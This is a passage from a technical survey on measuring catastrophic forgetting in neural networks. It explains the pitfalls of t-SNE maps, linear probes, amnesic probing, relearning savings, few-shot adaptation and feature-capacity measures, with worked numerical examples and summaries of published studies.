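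A joint map also shows harmless movement. When the toy network's representation rotates by 90 degrees, the joint map has four groups instead of two, although a new readout would restore full accuracy. Separate maps of the two checkpoints would be identical if t-SNE started from the same positions for both, because a rotation preserves every distance between images. Drawing both kinds is useful because the joint map shows whether the activations moved, and the separate maps show whether each image still has the same neighbours.

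All the maps in a comparison need the same perplexity, number of images, number of steps and random seed, and the paper should report these settings. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016), two well-separated clusters gave recognisable maps at perplexities between 5 and 50, but a perplexity of 2 brought out meaningless local variation. Stopping too early squeezed the clusters into lines or points. Some datasets also gave markedly different maps on repeated runs, so the whole comparison needs repeating with other seeds.

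The size of a cluster on the map doesn't reflect its size in the original space. Step 2 gives images in sparse regions a wider neighbourhood, which evens out the density. When Wattenberg and colleagues made one cluster ten times as spread out as another, the two looked about the same size on the map.

Distances between clusters are also unreliable. In another test, one pair of clusters was five times as far apart as another pair. With 50 points per cluster, the map showed this fairly well at a perplexity of 50, but with 200 points per cluster, it didn't at any perplexity tested. So an old class that seems to have spread out or moved closer to a new class may not have done so.

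### Separable classes that look mixed

Suppose a network produces 512 activations for each image from two old classes. Each activation has variance 1 within a class, and the class means differ by 4 in one activation and are equal in the other 511. The best linear classifier puts a threshold on that one activation, halfway between the means and two standard deviations from each, and is right 97.7 percent of the time.

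t-SNE uses all 512 activations. The average squared distance between two images of the same class is 2 × 512 = 1,024, and between images of different classes it is 1,024 + 4² = 1,040. The squared distances vary with a standard deviation of about 64, four times the gap between the averages. An image's nearest neighbours therefore say little about its class.

The silhouette score measures how well the classes cluster. For each image, let a be its average distance to the other images of its class and b its average distance to the images of the nearest other class. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, averaged over all images. It runs from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means almost no separation. Here a is about 32.00 and b about 32.25.

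The table gives approximate values for 100 images per class.

| Measure in the original space | Value | With no class information |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible linear classifier | 97.7% | 50% |
| Class-mean classifier fitted to the 200 images, tested on new ones | 94% | 50% |
| Classifier that copies the label of the single nearest image | 70% | 50% |
| Share of the 30 nearest images that have the same class | 61% | 50% |
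| Silhouette score | 0.01 | 0 |

A t-SNE map of these images would probably show a single cloud, with the two colours mixed or at most leaning towards opposite sides. The class-mean classifier does much better because averaging 100 images cancels most of the noise in the irrelevant activations, while t-SNE compares images one pair at a time.

The same thing could happen during forgetting. If the class means originally differed by 20, the average squared distance between classes would be 1,424, and the map would show two separate groups. If later training reduced the difference to 4, the groups would merge on the map, but the best linear classifier would lose only about 2 points of accuracy.

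t-SNE can also fail to show strong clusters in real data. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) gives several examples. Tuning the settings didn't solve the problem, because a lower divergence sometimes came with a worse picture of the clusters.

### Clusters that are weak or absent in the data

A t-SNE map can also easily show clusters that aren't in the data. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 points from a single random cloud in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the map seemed to contain dramatic clusters, while at 30 the points were spread almost evenly. If groups appear only after an experimenter lowers the perplexity, they may be noise.

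Even at a sensible perplexity, the map can't show how strong a cluster is. Bergam and colleagues attribute this to step 1, where adding the same constant C to every squared distance between images doesn't change the probabilities. It multiplies every term in the formula's numerator and denominator by exp(−C / 2σ_i²), so the factor cancels. The possible maps therefore stay the same.

For example, suppose the squared distance is 1 between any two images of the same class and 9 between any two images of different classes. The silhouette score is (3 − 1) / 3 = 0.67. Now give every image an extra activation of its own, equal to √500 for that image and zero for all the others. This adds 1,000 to every squared distance. The distances become 31.64 and 31.76, and the silhouette score falls to 0.004, but t-SNE can still draw the same two clean groups.

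Bergam and colleagues prove that for any clustered dataset, there is another with the same t-SNE maps at every perplexity but a silhouette score as close to zero as one likes. They also prove that any map t-SNE can produce can come from points that are all almost equally far apart. When they altered measurements of 2,638 single cells to make the clusters much weaker, the new map was hard to tell from the original map.

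These counterparts are constructed deliberately, but random variation in many activations has a similar effect, because it adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. This can help, since part of the noise then doesn't affect the map. But it can also hide forgetting, because two checkpoints can give equally clean maps even when the classes in the later one are much closer together relative to the spread within each class. Many experimenters first reduce the activations with principal component analysis. The added amount then no longer cancels exactly, but in tests by Bergam and colleagues, data with very different cluster strengths still gave similar maps.

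Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) prove in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the original space. So a map without groups is some evidence that the classes are not widely separated. However, Yang and colleagues found that real datasets often violate the assumptions behind such guarantees.

Adding a single point to the data can hide real clusters in a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues mapped 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both. When they added a point at the mean of all the data, the two clusters disappeared from the map. In many dimensions, almost every point is closer to the centre than to any other point. In the 512-activation example, an image's squared distance to the centre is about 516, while its squared distance to another image averages more than 1,000. An experimenter who includes the overall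 mean as a marker could cause this by accident, and including class means may also distort the map. It is safer to run t-SNE on the images alone and add markers afterwards.

t-SNE also draws outliers too close to the rest. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, it mixed the frauds in with the ordinary transactions, while principal component analysis kept most of them apart. If a few old-task images drift far from the others during later training, a t-SNE map may not show it.

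### Old and new features on the same map

Kim and Han (2023), in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, used a joint map to test whether networks change at all during a task sequence. They trained a ResNet-18 on 500 ImageNet classes and then on five more groups of 100. They took 20 images from each of five classes in the last group and ran them through both the backbone saved after the first 500 classes and the final one. This gave 200 dots on a single map.

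For four methods that restrict changes to the features (LUCIR, POD, AANet and AFC), the old and new dots overlapped for most images. For fine-tuning with a small replay store, and for a network trained jointly on all the classes, the old and new dots formed clusters in different regions.

The mapped classes came from the last group, which the first backbone had never trained on, so overlap means that the backbone had learned almost nothing new about these classes in five stages of training. Kim and Han checked this by retraining the readout on the full ImageNet training set and measuring accuracy on all 1,000 classes.

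| Training method | Old and new features on the map | Accuracy with the first backbone | Accuracy with the final backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 20 stored images per class | Apart | 60.4% | 52.2% |
| Joint training | Apart | 60.4% | 70.8% |
| LUCIR | Overlapping | 62.1% | 62.8% |
| POD | Overlapping | 62.9% | 62.6% |
| AANet | Overlapping | 62.5% | 62.8% |
| AFC | Overlapping | 62.9% | 62.9% |

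The overlap agrees well with the accuracies, which changed by less than a point. But the first two rows show the same pattern on the map, although one network lost 8.2 points and the other gained 10.4, so features that move apart can be getting better or worse. If the final joint network also started from new random weights, its features would have landed elsewhere for that reason alone.

Kim and Han also froze the backbone after the first 500 classes and trained only a readout for each new group of classes. Final accuracy was 60.5 percent, higher than seven of the eight existing methods they compared. A method can therefore score well on ordinary accuracy and show no visible forgetting on a t-SNE map because its backbone has stopped learning.

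*Learning Bayesian Sparse Networks with Full Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Gong, Yan and colleagues, 2022) uses a different reference, a network trained on only one CIFAR-10 task, as an example of no forgetting. The paper maps this network's representation of the task together with that of the continually trained network at the end of the sequence. The two sets of dots stayed close with the paper's own method, which keeps most units inactive. With Dark Experience Replay, which stores the network's earlier outputs along with old images, the representation had drifted far from the reference.

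The two methods differed much less in accuracy than in their maps. With 200 stored images, the average accuracy over all tasks was 91.4 percent for Dark Experience Replay and 92.9 percent for the sparse method when the network knew which task an image came from. With larger stores, the gaps were 0.6 and 1.7 points. Without the task label, the gap was 4 to 7 points, so some of the drift may have made it harder to tell the tasks apart.

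A network trained on one task alone is also a questionable reference, because it can learn equally good features but arrange them differently, and a joint map would show that difference as drift. The checkpoint saved just after training on the task avoids this problem because the final network developed from it.

### Classes that dissolve during later training

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Incremental Continual Learning with Adaptive Classification Criterion*, give a clear example of the usual before-and-after comparison. They fine-tuned a language model, RoBERTa, on four text-classification tasks. The first, QNLI, is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, so it has two classes. The table describes the maps of the QNLI test data and gives the model's accuracy on QNLI just after learning it and at the end of training.

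| Method | Map at the end of the sequence | Accuracy just after the task | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nearly uniform, no groups | 87.78% | 50.21% |
| Contrastive training | Severe drift, some grouping | 88.68% | 61.74% |
| Replay | Boundary indistinct | 87.79% | 70.11% |
| Contrastive training with replay and a penalty on changed similarities | Two clear groups | 88.70% | 85.68% |

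The order of the maps matches the order of the accuracies, which supports reading them as a picture of forgetting. But the fine-tuned network's 50.21 percent, where chance is 50 percent, is the accuracy of its own readout. Luo and colleagues did not report a linear probe for that network, so its two classes could still be partly separable, as in the 512-activation example.

The two contrastive methods classify each test sentence by its nearest neighbours among stored examples, whose representations come from the current network, and use no trained readout. Their accuracies therefore measure the original activations directly, so the 61.74 percent accuracy is better evidence of a damaged representation than the map beside it.

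The training method can itself make a t-SNE map look stable. In *Learning with Preserving for Continual Multitask Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) mapped the representation of motion-sensor data after each of three tasks about the quality of physical exercises. Their method kept the clusters coherent, and they judge its maps better than the baselines' maps. But the method penalises changes during training in the distances between inputs that share a label in the current task. Since t-SNE works from distances, we would expect some stability on the map whether or not the old tasks benefit. The method's average accuracy was 88.2 percent, against 81.6 for plain fine-tuning, but the standard deviations were 12.0 and 15.4 points, so the advantage is uncertain.

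Maps can also group images by how the network fails on them. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Analytics on Network Forgetting for Task-Incremental Learning*, selected old images that the network had once classified correctly but now misclassified. For each image, they calculated how strongly the loss depended on each filter and used these values instead of activations. They mapped the images with UMAP, a method related to t-SNE, so that images affected by the same faulty filters would be close together. In a test on Split MNIST, all the forgotten images for one pair of digits were 2s that the network now misclassified as 3s. Within the small clusters they inspected, the 2s were written similarly.

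Bergam and colleagues found that UMAP shares some of t-SNE's problems, including that when distances are nearly equal, tiny changes in them can change the map a lot. Looking at the images in each cluster, as Li and colleagues did, is a reasonable safeguard because it doesn't depend on the map's geometry.

### Mapping hidden units instead of images

In the maps so far, each dot is an input. Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, instead made each dot a hidden unit at one moment of training. Their method, M-PHATE, has four steps:

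1. Record each unit's activations on a fixed sample of inputs at many moments, and rescale them to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Connect units at the same moment according to how similar their activations are, and connect each unit to itself at other moments in the same way. All other connections are zero.
3. Treat the connections as the probabilities of a random walk from dot to dot.
4. Place the dots in two or three dimensions so that those with similar walks are close together.

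The resulting map shows each unit's path through training. On Split MNIST, Gigante and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 400 units and recorded them every 50 batches. Networks that performed well kept their structure when the task changed. In those trained with Adam, a common optimiser, the connections between units tended to change rapidly, which the researchers call structural collapse.

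To quantify this, they clustered the units on the map before and after each switch and measured how well the two groupings agreed. Agreement had a correlation of −0.94 with the final loss averaged over all tasks, and −0.86 on CIFAR-10. The strength of this evidence is hard to judge. The average loss ranged from about 0.04 when the network was given the task identity to about 4 when it had to choose among all ten digits, so much of the correlation may come from differences between the test settings. The groupings also depend on the map, which has distortions.

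M-PHATE can make a harmless change look like forgetting. If later training permuted the units, each unit's path would jump to a new place on the map, although a linear probe would score the same. The method is most useful for finding when units change roles, so that the experimenter can examine those moments with other measures. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024) extends it to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time.

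### Numbers to report beside a map

Nearest-neighbour accuracy in the original space is the closest numerical counterpart to a t-SNE map, since both depend on which images are near each other. The experimenter should use the same number of neighbours at every checkpoint, though the exact number may matter little. When Luo and colleagues varied this number, accuracy stayed between 80.24 and 80.28 percent for their full method and between 59.02 and 60.12 percent for contrastive training alone.

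The silhouette score also measures how compact the classes are. In the example with the extra activations, it fell from 0.67 to 0.004 while every image kept the same nearest neighbours, so nearest-neighbour accuracy would have stayed at 100 percent. A low silhouette score alone is not evidence of lost information, particularly in a layer with many noisy activations. A linear probe can show that classes are still linearly separable when images' nearest neighbours are often from the wrong class.

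An experimenter can also measure how faithful the map is by listing each image's ten nearest neighbours in the original space and counting how many are still among its ten nearest on the map. Gigante and colleagues did this for hidden units instead of images, comparing units at the same moment of training in a network with 192 units. M-PHATE kept 26 percent of the neighbours and ordinary t-SNE kept 6 percent, compared with about 5 percent for random placement.

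## Checking whether the network can use what a probe finds

A high probe score on an old task shows that an outside classifier can read information relevant to the task from the network's activations, but not that the network's own later layers use this information or that the network could regain the skill with little training. Those last two claims each need a separate test.

The toy network shows that a probe can find information the network doesn't use correctly. After the 90-degree rotation, a new probe separates the classes perfectly by their second coordinate. The old readout multiplies that coordinate by zero, so the network doesn't use it. A small change would still restore the skill, because raising the readout's second weight from 0 to 0.1 makes every answer right. After the 180-degree rotation, the old readout does use the coordinate that separates the classes, but it gets every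 answer wrong.

After the collapse, no probe can separate the classes, yet the network can again relearn the task in a few training steps. The collapse set one backbone weight to 0. Raising that weight to 0.1 puts the classes at (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0), and the old readout then classifies both correctly. A probe on the last layer can therefore miss an ability that a few training steps would restore, and it can also find information that the network doesn't use.

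### Information that no answer depends on

Networks often encode information that their task does not require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to predict whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the answer. They then trained a probe to tell past from present tense in other sentences.

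In the simplest network, the probe reached 82.2 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50 percent. After training on the same number of sentences in mixed tenses, it reached 82.4 percent. The comparison covered four kinds of network and included probes for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural. Probe scores for the two versions of the training data never differed by more than 3 points.

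Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. When the embeddings started from random values instead, the tense scores fell to between 61 and 64 percent. They were still above chance and still about the same whether or not tense could have helped.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which the network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the c well above chance, although the letter had nothing to do with the answer. Networks with smaller representations did the task equally well but held less information about the c.

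In continual learning, a network trained on cats and dogs and then on vehicles may still produce activations that separate cats from dogs, even when none of its current answers depend on that difference.

### Removing what the probe found

An intervention test changes the activations and measures what happens to the network's answers. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes the information that a probe found and measures the effect on the network's main task. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists the checks that make up the full test. For an old task in a continually trained network, they would run as follows:

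1. Fit a linear probe for the old task and confirm that it beats guessing.
2. Remove the probe's directions from the activations, pass the result through the remaining layers, and measure the network's accuracy.
3. Remove the same number of random directions instead, and check that accuracy falls less.
4. Add the information back, and check that accuracy returns to near its original level.

For a probe with a single list of weights w, step 2 replaces each activation vector h with

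h − (w · h / w · w) w

which leaves nothing along the direction of w. In the toy network after a turn of 60 degrees, class A is at (0.5, 0.87) and class B at (−0.5, −0.87), and the old readout is still 100 percent accurate. If the probe's weights are (0.5, 0.87), the removal moves both classes to (0, 0), and the network's accuracy drops to 50 percent. The readout was therefore using that direction.

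A different probe could lead an experimenter to conclude wrongly that the network doesn't use the class information. A probe with weights (0, 1) also separates the classes perfectly, but removing its direction leaves them at (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), and the old readout still gets every answer right. The usual remedy is to fit a new probe after each removal and continue until no probe does better than chance. This can remove more than necessary, so the 2025 paper tests more precise alternatives. One of them, mean projection, removes only the direction that connects the class means.

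Removing random directions guards against the opposite error, which is to mistake general damage from the removal for evidence that the network uses what the probe found. *Arithmetic with Language Models*, a 2023 study of addition, removed the directions that predicted the sum of two numbers. Removing the same amount along random directions left the accuracy at 100 percent. But this control can be too easy to pass, because activations often vary mostly along a few dozen of a layer's 512 directions, and a random direction then captures little of that variation. A stricter control would remove directions that account for as much variation as the probe's.

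Activation patching swaps information between inputs. For example, an experimenter can replace part of the activations for a cat image with the same part from a dog image. If the network's answer shifts from cat to dog, the later layers use that part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that patching tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour, while amnesic probing tests the effect of removing it.

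Ravichander and colleagues argue that if a network keeps its accuracy after a property is removed from its representations, it doesn't need that property. A fall in accuracy is weaker evidence that the network needs the property, since the removal may have taken out other useful information too.

A network that has forgotten a task may also have little accuracy left to lose on it. After plain fine-tuning on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, Davari and colleagues' network was only 11 points above chance on the first task, so removing the probe's directions could lower its accuracy by at most 11 points. The test would be more informative on the checkpoint saved just after the old task, where it can show which directions the network used when it could still do the task.

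Measuring the final network's accuracy on its latest tasks after the removal would also be useful. If that accuracy falls, the latest tasks depend on the same directions, and some of the old task's probe score may be due to them.

### Counting the steps to relearn

Relearning tests whether a network can regain a skill cheaply. Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced the idea in 1885 in studies of human memory. Someone who can't recall a list may still learn it faster the second time, and the reduction in effort is known as savings. For a neural network, the test has these steps:

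1. Record the network's accuracy on the old task just after learning it, and choose a target, such as 95 percent of that accuracy.
2. After the last task, train the final network on the old task again and test it every few steps.
3. Count the steps, or the labelled examples, that it needs to reach the target.
4. Do the same with an exclusion network, using the same data, batch size and learning rate.

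Then

savings = 1 − (steps for the full network / steps for the exclusion network).

In an invented example, the network first learned the task in 200 steps and relearns it in 40, while the exclusion network needs 50. Relearning takes 80 percent fewer steps than learning the task the first time, but only 20 percent fewer than the exclusion network needs. The rest of the saving comes from general features that the other tasks also teach. Hess and colleagues found that such features could account for nearly all of what a network seemed to remember.

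The full network still has its old readout for this task, while the exclusion network has none. Giving both networks a new readout tests what the backbone retains. Letting the full network keep its old readout tests the network as a whole, but then some of the savings may come from the readout. The learning rate should also be low enough for relearning to take many steps. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, found savings of about 18 percent for facts taught to a language model, but this amounted to less than one update.

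Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, were the first to measure savings in a study of catastrophic forgetting. They repeated an experiment by McCloskey and Cohen in which a network with 50 hidden units learned to add. The network trained on 16 sums involving 1, such as 1 + 4, for 40 passes, and then on 16 sums involving 2. After five passes through the new sums, it got an average of 2.8 of the 16 old ones right.

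They then trained the network on the old sums again. Accuracy rose from 12.5 to 86.3 percent in three passes and to 97.5 percent in five. Most of the early recovery was probably not specific to what the network had learned before. As a control, the retraining set for the main comparison also contained sums involving 3, which were new to the network, and for the first five passes it did about as well on these as on the old sums.

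The savings appeared over a longer period, as the network made significantly fewer errors on the old sums than on the new ones across the first 25 passes. A network that trained on both sets from the start learned them equally well, so the old sums weren't simply easier.

Hetherington and Seidenberg concluded that a few reminders should prevent most of the forgetting. In another simulation, they introduced new sums gradually while phasing out the old ones. Thirty-five passes after the network had last trained on the sums involving 1, it still got 91 percent of them right.

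Savings don't always appear. In *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, French (1999) notes that later work found cases of forgetting that quick retraining did not reverse. He also describes an experiment in which rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then 8 seconds, then 40 seconds again. They adjusted to the 40-second delay no faster the second time.

### When retention and relearning disagree

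Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, compared four optimisers, the rules that turn training errors into weight changes. They trained small networks in four phases, first on one pair of MNIST digits, then on another pair, and then on each pair again. The networks received one image per step, and a phase ended when running accuracy had stayed at 90 percent for five steps.

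Retention is accuracy on the first pair after the network has mastered the second. The relearning score compares the number of steps the network took to learn the first pair originally with the number it took to relearn it. The table gives averages over 500 runs, with the ratio calculated from those averages.

| Optimiser | Rank on retention | Steps the first time | Steps the second time | First ÷ second | Rank on relearning |
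|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSProp | 1 | 60 | 49 | 1.22 | 2 |
| Plain gradient descent | 2 | 106 | 52 | 2.03 | 1 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 3 (tied) | 136 | 155 | 0.88 | 3 |
| Adam | 3 (tied) | 83 | 136 | 0.61 | 4 |

RMSProp retained much more than the other optimizers, but plain gradient descent had the best relearning score, so which one ranks first depends on the measure. Part of plain gradient descent's lead comes from how slowly it learned the first time. It and RMSProp needed almost the same number of steps to relearn.

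With Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, retention was below 0.1 percent for all four optimisers, so it could not distinguish between them. Relearning time still could, but every optimiser took longer the second time. Plain gradient descent took 76 steps instead of 58, and Adam took 153 instead of 60.

Relearning the first pair of classes more slowly than a new network would learn them doesn't prove that the network kept nothing. A new network starts with small random weights, while a network that has just mastered two other classes may first have to undo a strong tendency to choose them. A better comparison would be a network trained only on the second pair before starting on the first. With two tasks, training this exclusion network takes little compute. The comparison would also show whether plain gradient descent's twofold speed-up on MNIST came from remembering the first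 pair or from general experience with digits.

Ashley and colleagues also measured activation overlap, based on an idea French proposed in 1991. For two images, they multiplied each hidden unit's two activations and averaged the products over all units. French argued that high overlap causes forgetting. On MNIST, however, RMSProp had more overlap than either form of gradient descent and still had the best retention. Ashley and colleagues recommend reporting at least retention and relearning, because the choice between them can change a study's conclusions.

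### Adapting with few labels

Relearning can take many steps and a lot of data. Few-shot adaptation instead trains the network on a small, fixed number of labelled examples and measures how much accuracy they restore. It suits cases where someone will adapt the network anyway. *Improving Representational Continuity with Supervised Continued Pretraining* (Sun, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which an organisation trains a model on satellite images of North America and later of Africa. Laboratories with few labelled images of their own then adapt the released model to either region.

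They trained networks on sequences of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tasks, then adapted each final network to every task with 10 percent of the labelled data, about 1,000 images for a CIFAR-10 task and 250 for a CIFAR-100 task. They compared a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear probe with fine-tuning the whole network. The table gives average accuracy over the two datasets.

| Training on the sequence | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe | Fine-tuning everything |
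|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 77.64% | 88.30% | 93.46% |
| Unsupervised continual learning | 82.45% | 88.21% | 87.06% |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 85.87% | 90.91% | 91.05% |
| Dark Experience Replay | 84.78% | 90.68% | 93.26% |
| New readout first, then all layers | 83.95% | 90.20% | 93.74% |

Synaptic Intelligence beat plain training by 8.2 points with nearest neighbours and by 2.6 with a linear probe, but was 2.4 points behind it after fine-tuning. Unsupervised continual learning, which trains without labels, was 6.4 points behind. Dark Experience Replay and plain training differed by only 0.2 points, too little to rank them.

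The last method in the table does well throughout. For each new task, it first trains the readout with the backbone frozen, then trains all the layers together. Starting with a readout that already fits the existing features reduces how much they are distorted.

These results are good evidence that the best method depends on how people will use the network, but weaker evidence about memory. Fine-tuning can teach a network a great deal from 1,000 images, and the comparison lacks a control network that was never trained on the task. Plain training may do best because it leaves the network easier to change, even if it preserves less of what the network had learned.

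Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, used much smaller budgets. They saved a checkpoint after each task and adapted it to every task in the sequence, past and future. Each adaptation used 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 examples and ten gradient steps, after which they tested the model on the task's full test set.

Without any examples, plain sequential training often scored close to chance on old tasks, far below methods that replay stored images. With five examples per class, it recovered much of its accuracy and came close to the replay methods. On some sequences, one or two per class already made a large difference.

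Inamdar and colleagues compared these gains with those on tasks the network had not yet learned. The same adaptation helped old tasks significantly more, so general features alone don't explain the recovery. This control is useful because the old and future tasks share the same checkpoint. But where each task has its own classes, the output weights for old classes have already been trained and those for future classes have not, so the advantage could come from the readout, the backbone or both.

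They also propose a score called SAUCE for the speed of recovery. To compute it, they plot the error against the number of examples, rescale the errors so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is 0, and take the average height of the curve. Lower scores mean faster adaptation. Here are two invented networks with the same error at the start and at the end.

| Examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | SAUCE |
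|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of network A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Error of network B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The paper's printed formula subtracts the lowest error once from the whole area, instead of from the error at every point. This formula can give values above 1, so the scores in the table follow the verbal description.

The rescaling removes information about how much the network recovered. If a third network's error fell from 0.80 to 0.79 with one example and stayed there, its SAUCE would be 0.05, the best of the three. The score therefore has to be read alongside the accuracies. In the experiments, plain training adapted fastest by this measure, while the replay methods had high accuracy but improved more slowly with each example.

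Elastic weight consolidation became worse at adapting to future tasks over the longer sequences. Both it and Synaptic Intelligence restrict changes to the weights, which may help explain why Synaptic Intelligence fell behind after fine-tuning in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

### Whether a recoverable skill still counts

All the recovery measures are open to a strong objection. Someone using a deployed network to identify an animal needs the answer immediately and has no labelled photographs to retrain it with. For that person, a network that answers wrongly has lost the skill, even if a researcher could restore it quickly.

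Inamdar and colleagues suggest that adapting a network when an old task returns could replace much of the replay during training. They tested this by adapting a fresh copy of the checkpoint to each task, so their results don't show that a single network could recover several old tasks together. Adapting it to one task might make it forget another.

How much retraining a network needs to recover a task still matters when the task returns with labels. Ashley and colleagues describe a system whose limited resources make some forgetting inevitable, so relearning quickly matters more than retaining everything.

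For example, suppose an inspection system on a production line switches between products, and staff supply the correct label after each answer. When an old product returns, network A starts at 70 percent accuracy and climbs steadily to 95 percent over 300 items. Network B starts at 50 percent but climbs steadily to 95 percent over 50 items. If each product runs for 1,000 items, network A makes about 88 errors per run and network B about 61. If the product changes every 20 items, network A makes about 6 errors per run and network B about 8. Network B has forgotten more by the usual measure, but it is the better choice for long runs.

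## Following individual features through later training

Probe accuracy and relearning time each describe a whole task with one number. Suppose a network distinguishes dogs from trucks by fur, legs and the grass that dogs often stand on. If a probe's accuracy falls from 98 to 90 percent during later training, all three cues may have weakened a little, or the network may have lost fur and legs and kept only the grass. In the second case, the network would fail on a dog photographed indoors, but the probe's accuracy would not show this. Researchers have begun to separate such cases by following features, the individual input patterns that a network represents.

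### Features as directions

In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues write a layer's activations for an input x as a weighted sum:

a(x) = f₁(x) φ₁ + f₂(x) φ₂ + …

Here f₁(x) is how strongly feature 1 is present in the input, and φ₁ is its feature vector in activation space, whose length sets how strongly the layer represents the feature. The linear representation hypothesis is that features correspond to directions in activation space in this way. It holds for many features but not all.

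A layer can represent more features than it has activations, which researchers call superposition. For example, three feature vectors of length 1 can lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. A readout along φ₁, the vector for feature 1, gives 1 when only feature 1 is present and −0.5 when only one of the others is. A unit that sets negative values to zero therefore reads feature 1 perfectly when only one feature is present. When several are present, the readings interfere, so superposition works best when each feature is rare.

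One activation can mix several features, and a sparse autoencoder is meant to separate them. It multiplies the activations by a matrix to get a longer list of scores, keeps a few of the largest and sets the rest to zero. It then rebuilds the activations by adding up one learned vector for each score it kept. Each learned vector approximates a feature vector φ, and each score approximates an f.

### Capacity and misreading

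Later training can turn a feature vector, change its length, or do both. Masip and colleagues measure the lasting damage by the feature's allocated capacity, the degree to which the feature has a direction to itself:

C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j)²

The sum runs over all the layer's features, including i. Capacity is 1 when φ_i is at right angles to every other feature vector, and it falls when another vector turns towards φ_i. Shortening φ_i, which they call fading, lowers its capacity only if φ_i already overlaps with another feature vector. Even at full capacity, the network can misread a feature because later layers still use its old direction. Anthes and colleagues measured this readout misalignment for whole networks.

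The table shows both kinds of damage for two features. The old readout for feature 1 has weights (1, 0).

| Change | φ₁ | φ₂ | Capacity of feature 1 | Old readout gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | f₁ |
| Both turn by 90 degrees | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1 | −f₂ |
| Feature 1 fades by half | (0.5, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 f₁ |
| Feature 2 turns towards feature 1 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.74 | f₁ + 0.6 f₂ |
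| Feature 1 fades and feature 2 turns | (0.5, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.41 | 0.5 f₁ + 0.6 f₂ |

In this example, a linear readout can recover a feature perfectly even when its capacity is below 1. A readout with weights (1, −0.75) returns exactly f₁ in the fourth row, and one with weights (2, −1.5) does so in the last row. Masip and colleagues' claims that later layers cannot recover lost capacity, and that a perfect linear readout needs a capacity of 1, are therefore too strong here. However, these longer weight vectors amplify any noise in the activations, by 1.25 and 2.5 times. A linear readout can isolate a feature unless the feature's vector is a weighted sum of the others, as with the three vectors in the plane. Low capacity is therefore a serious warning in a crowded layer, but a mild one in a layer with room to spare.

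### Which new tasks damage old features

Masip and colleagues work out when this damage occurs in a small model whose features are known in advance. A readout w produces the prediction, and training on the new task uses squared error. Their rule for the average change in a feature vector at each step simplifies to

change in φ_i = η × average of [f_i(x) × (label − prediction)] × w

where η is the learning rate. Suppose φ = (1, 0), the feature has strength 1 in every new input, and the new readout is also (1, 0). The prediction is 1. If the new task's label is −1, the error is −2, and with η = 0.1 the vector shrinks to (0.8, 0). An old readout along the same direction now gets 0.8 instead of 1.

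In the best case, the new task never activates the old features, so f_i(x) is always 0 and their vectors don't change. The worst case in the theory is a feature that both tasks activate but that indicates opposite answers in each. A feature that the new task activates but that isn't useful for it is also at risk, because nothing in training favours keeping it.

Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, removes the protection that a feature has in the best case. A decay of 0.01 percent per step would leave an unused feature vector with 37 percent of its length after 10,000 steps. Having more readouts also raises the risk, because each update moves φ_i along the new readouts' directions. Every added readout leaves fewer directions in which training cannot move φ_i.

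To test this, the researchers trained a model on five tasks in a row, with 80 features squeezed into 20 activations. When the tasks shared no features, forgetting was close to zero. When they shared all their features, the model lost an average of 36 percent of its original performance on old tasks if the features were useless to the new task, 33 percent if they had opposite meanings in it, and 21 percent if they meant the same.

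The 21 percent is odd because a task that uses the same features in the same way should do no harm. A new linear probe lost almost no performance, and CKA between the checkpoints stayed high. The feature vectors had grown about 44 percent longer, which CKA does not detect. The old readouts had been fitted to the shorter vectors, so they no longer decoded the features correctly.

When the meanings were opposite, the probe lost 16 percent even though the features' capacity had risen. Masip and colleagues suggest that the arrangement of the features had changed. The old readout relied on two features overlapping in a way that cancelled interference, and the new task reversed the sign of that overlap. The formula for allocated capacity squares each overlap, so −0.5 and 0.5 give the same value and the measure cannot detect the reversal.

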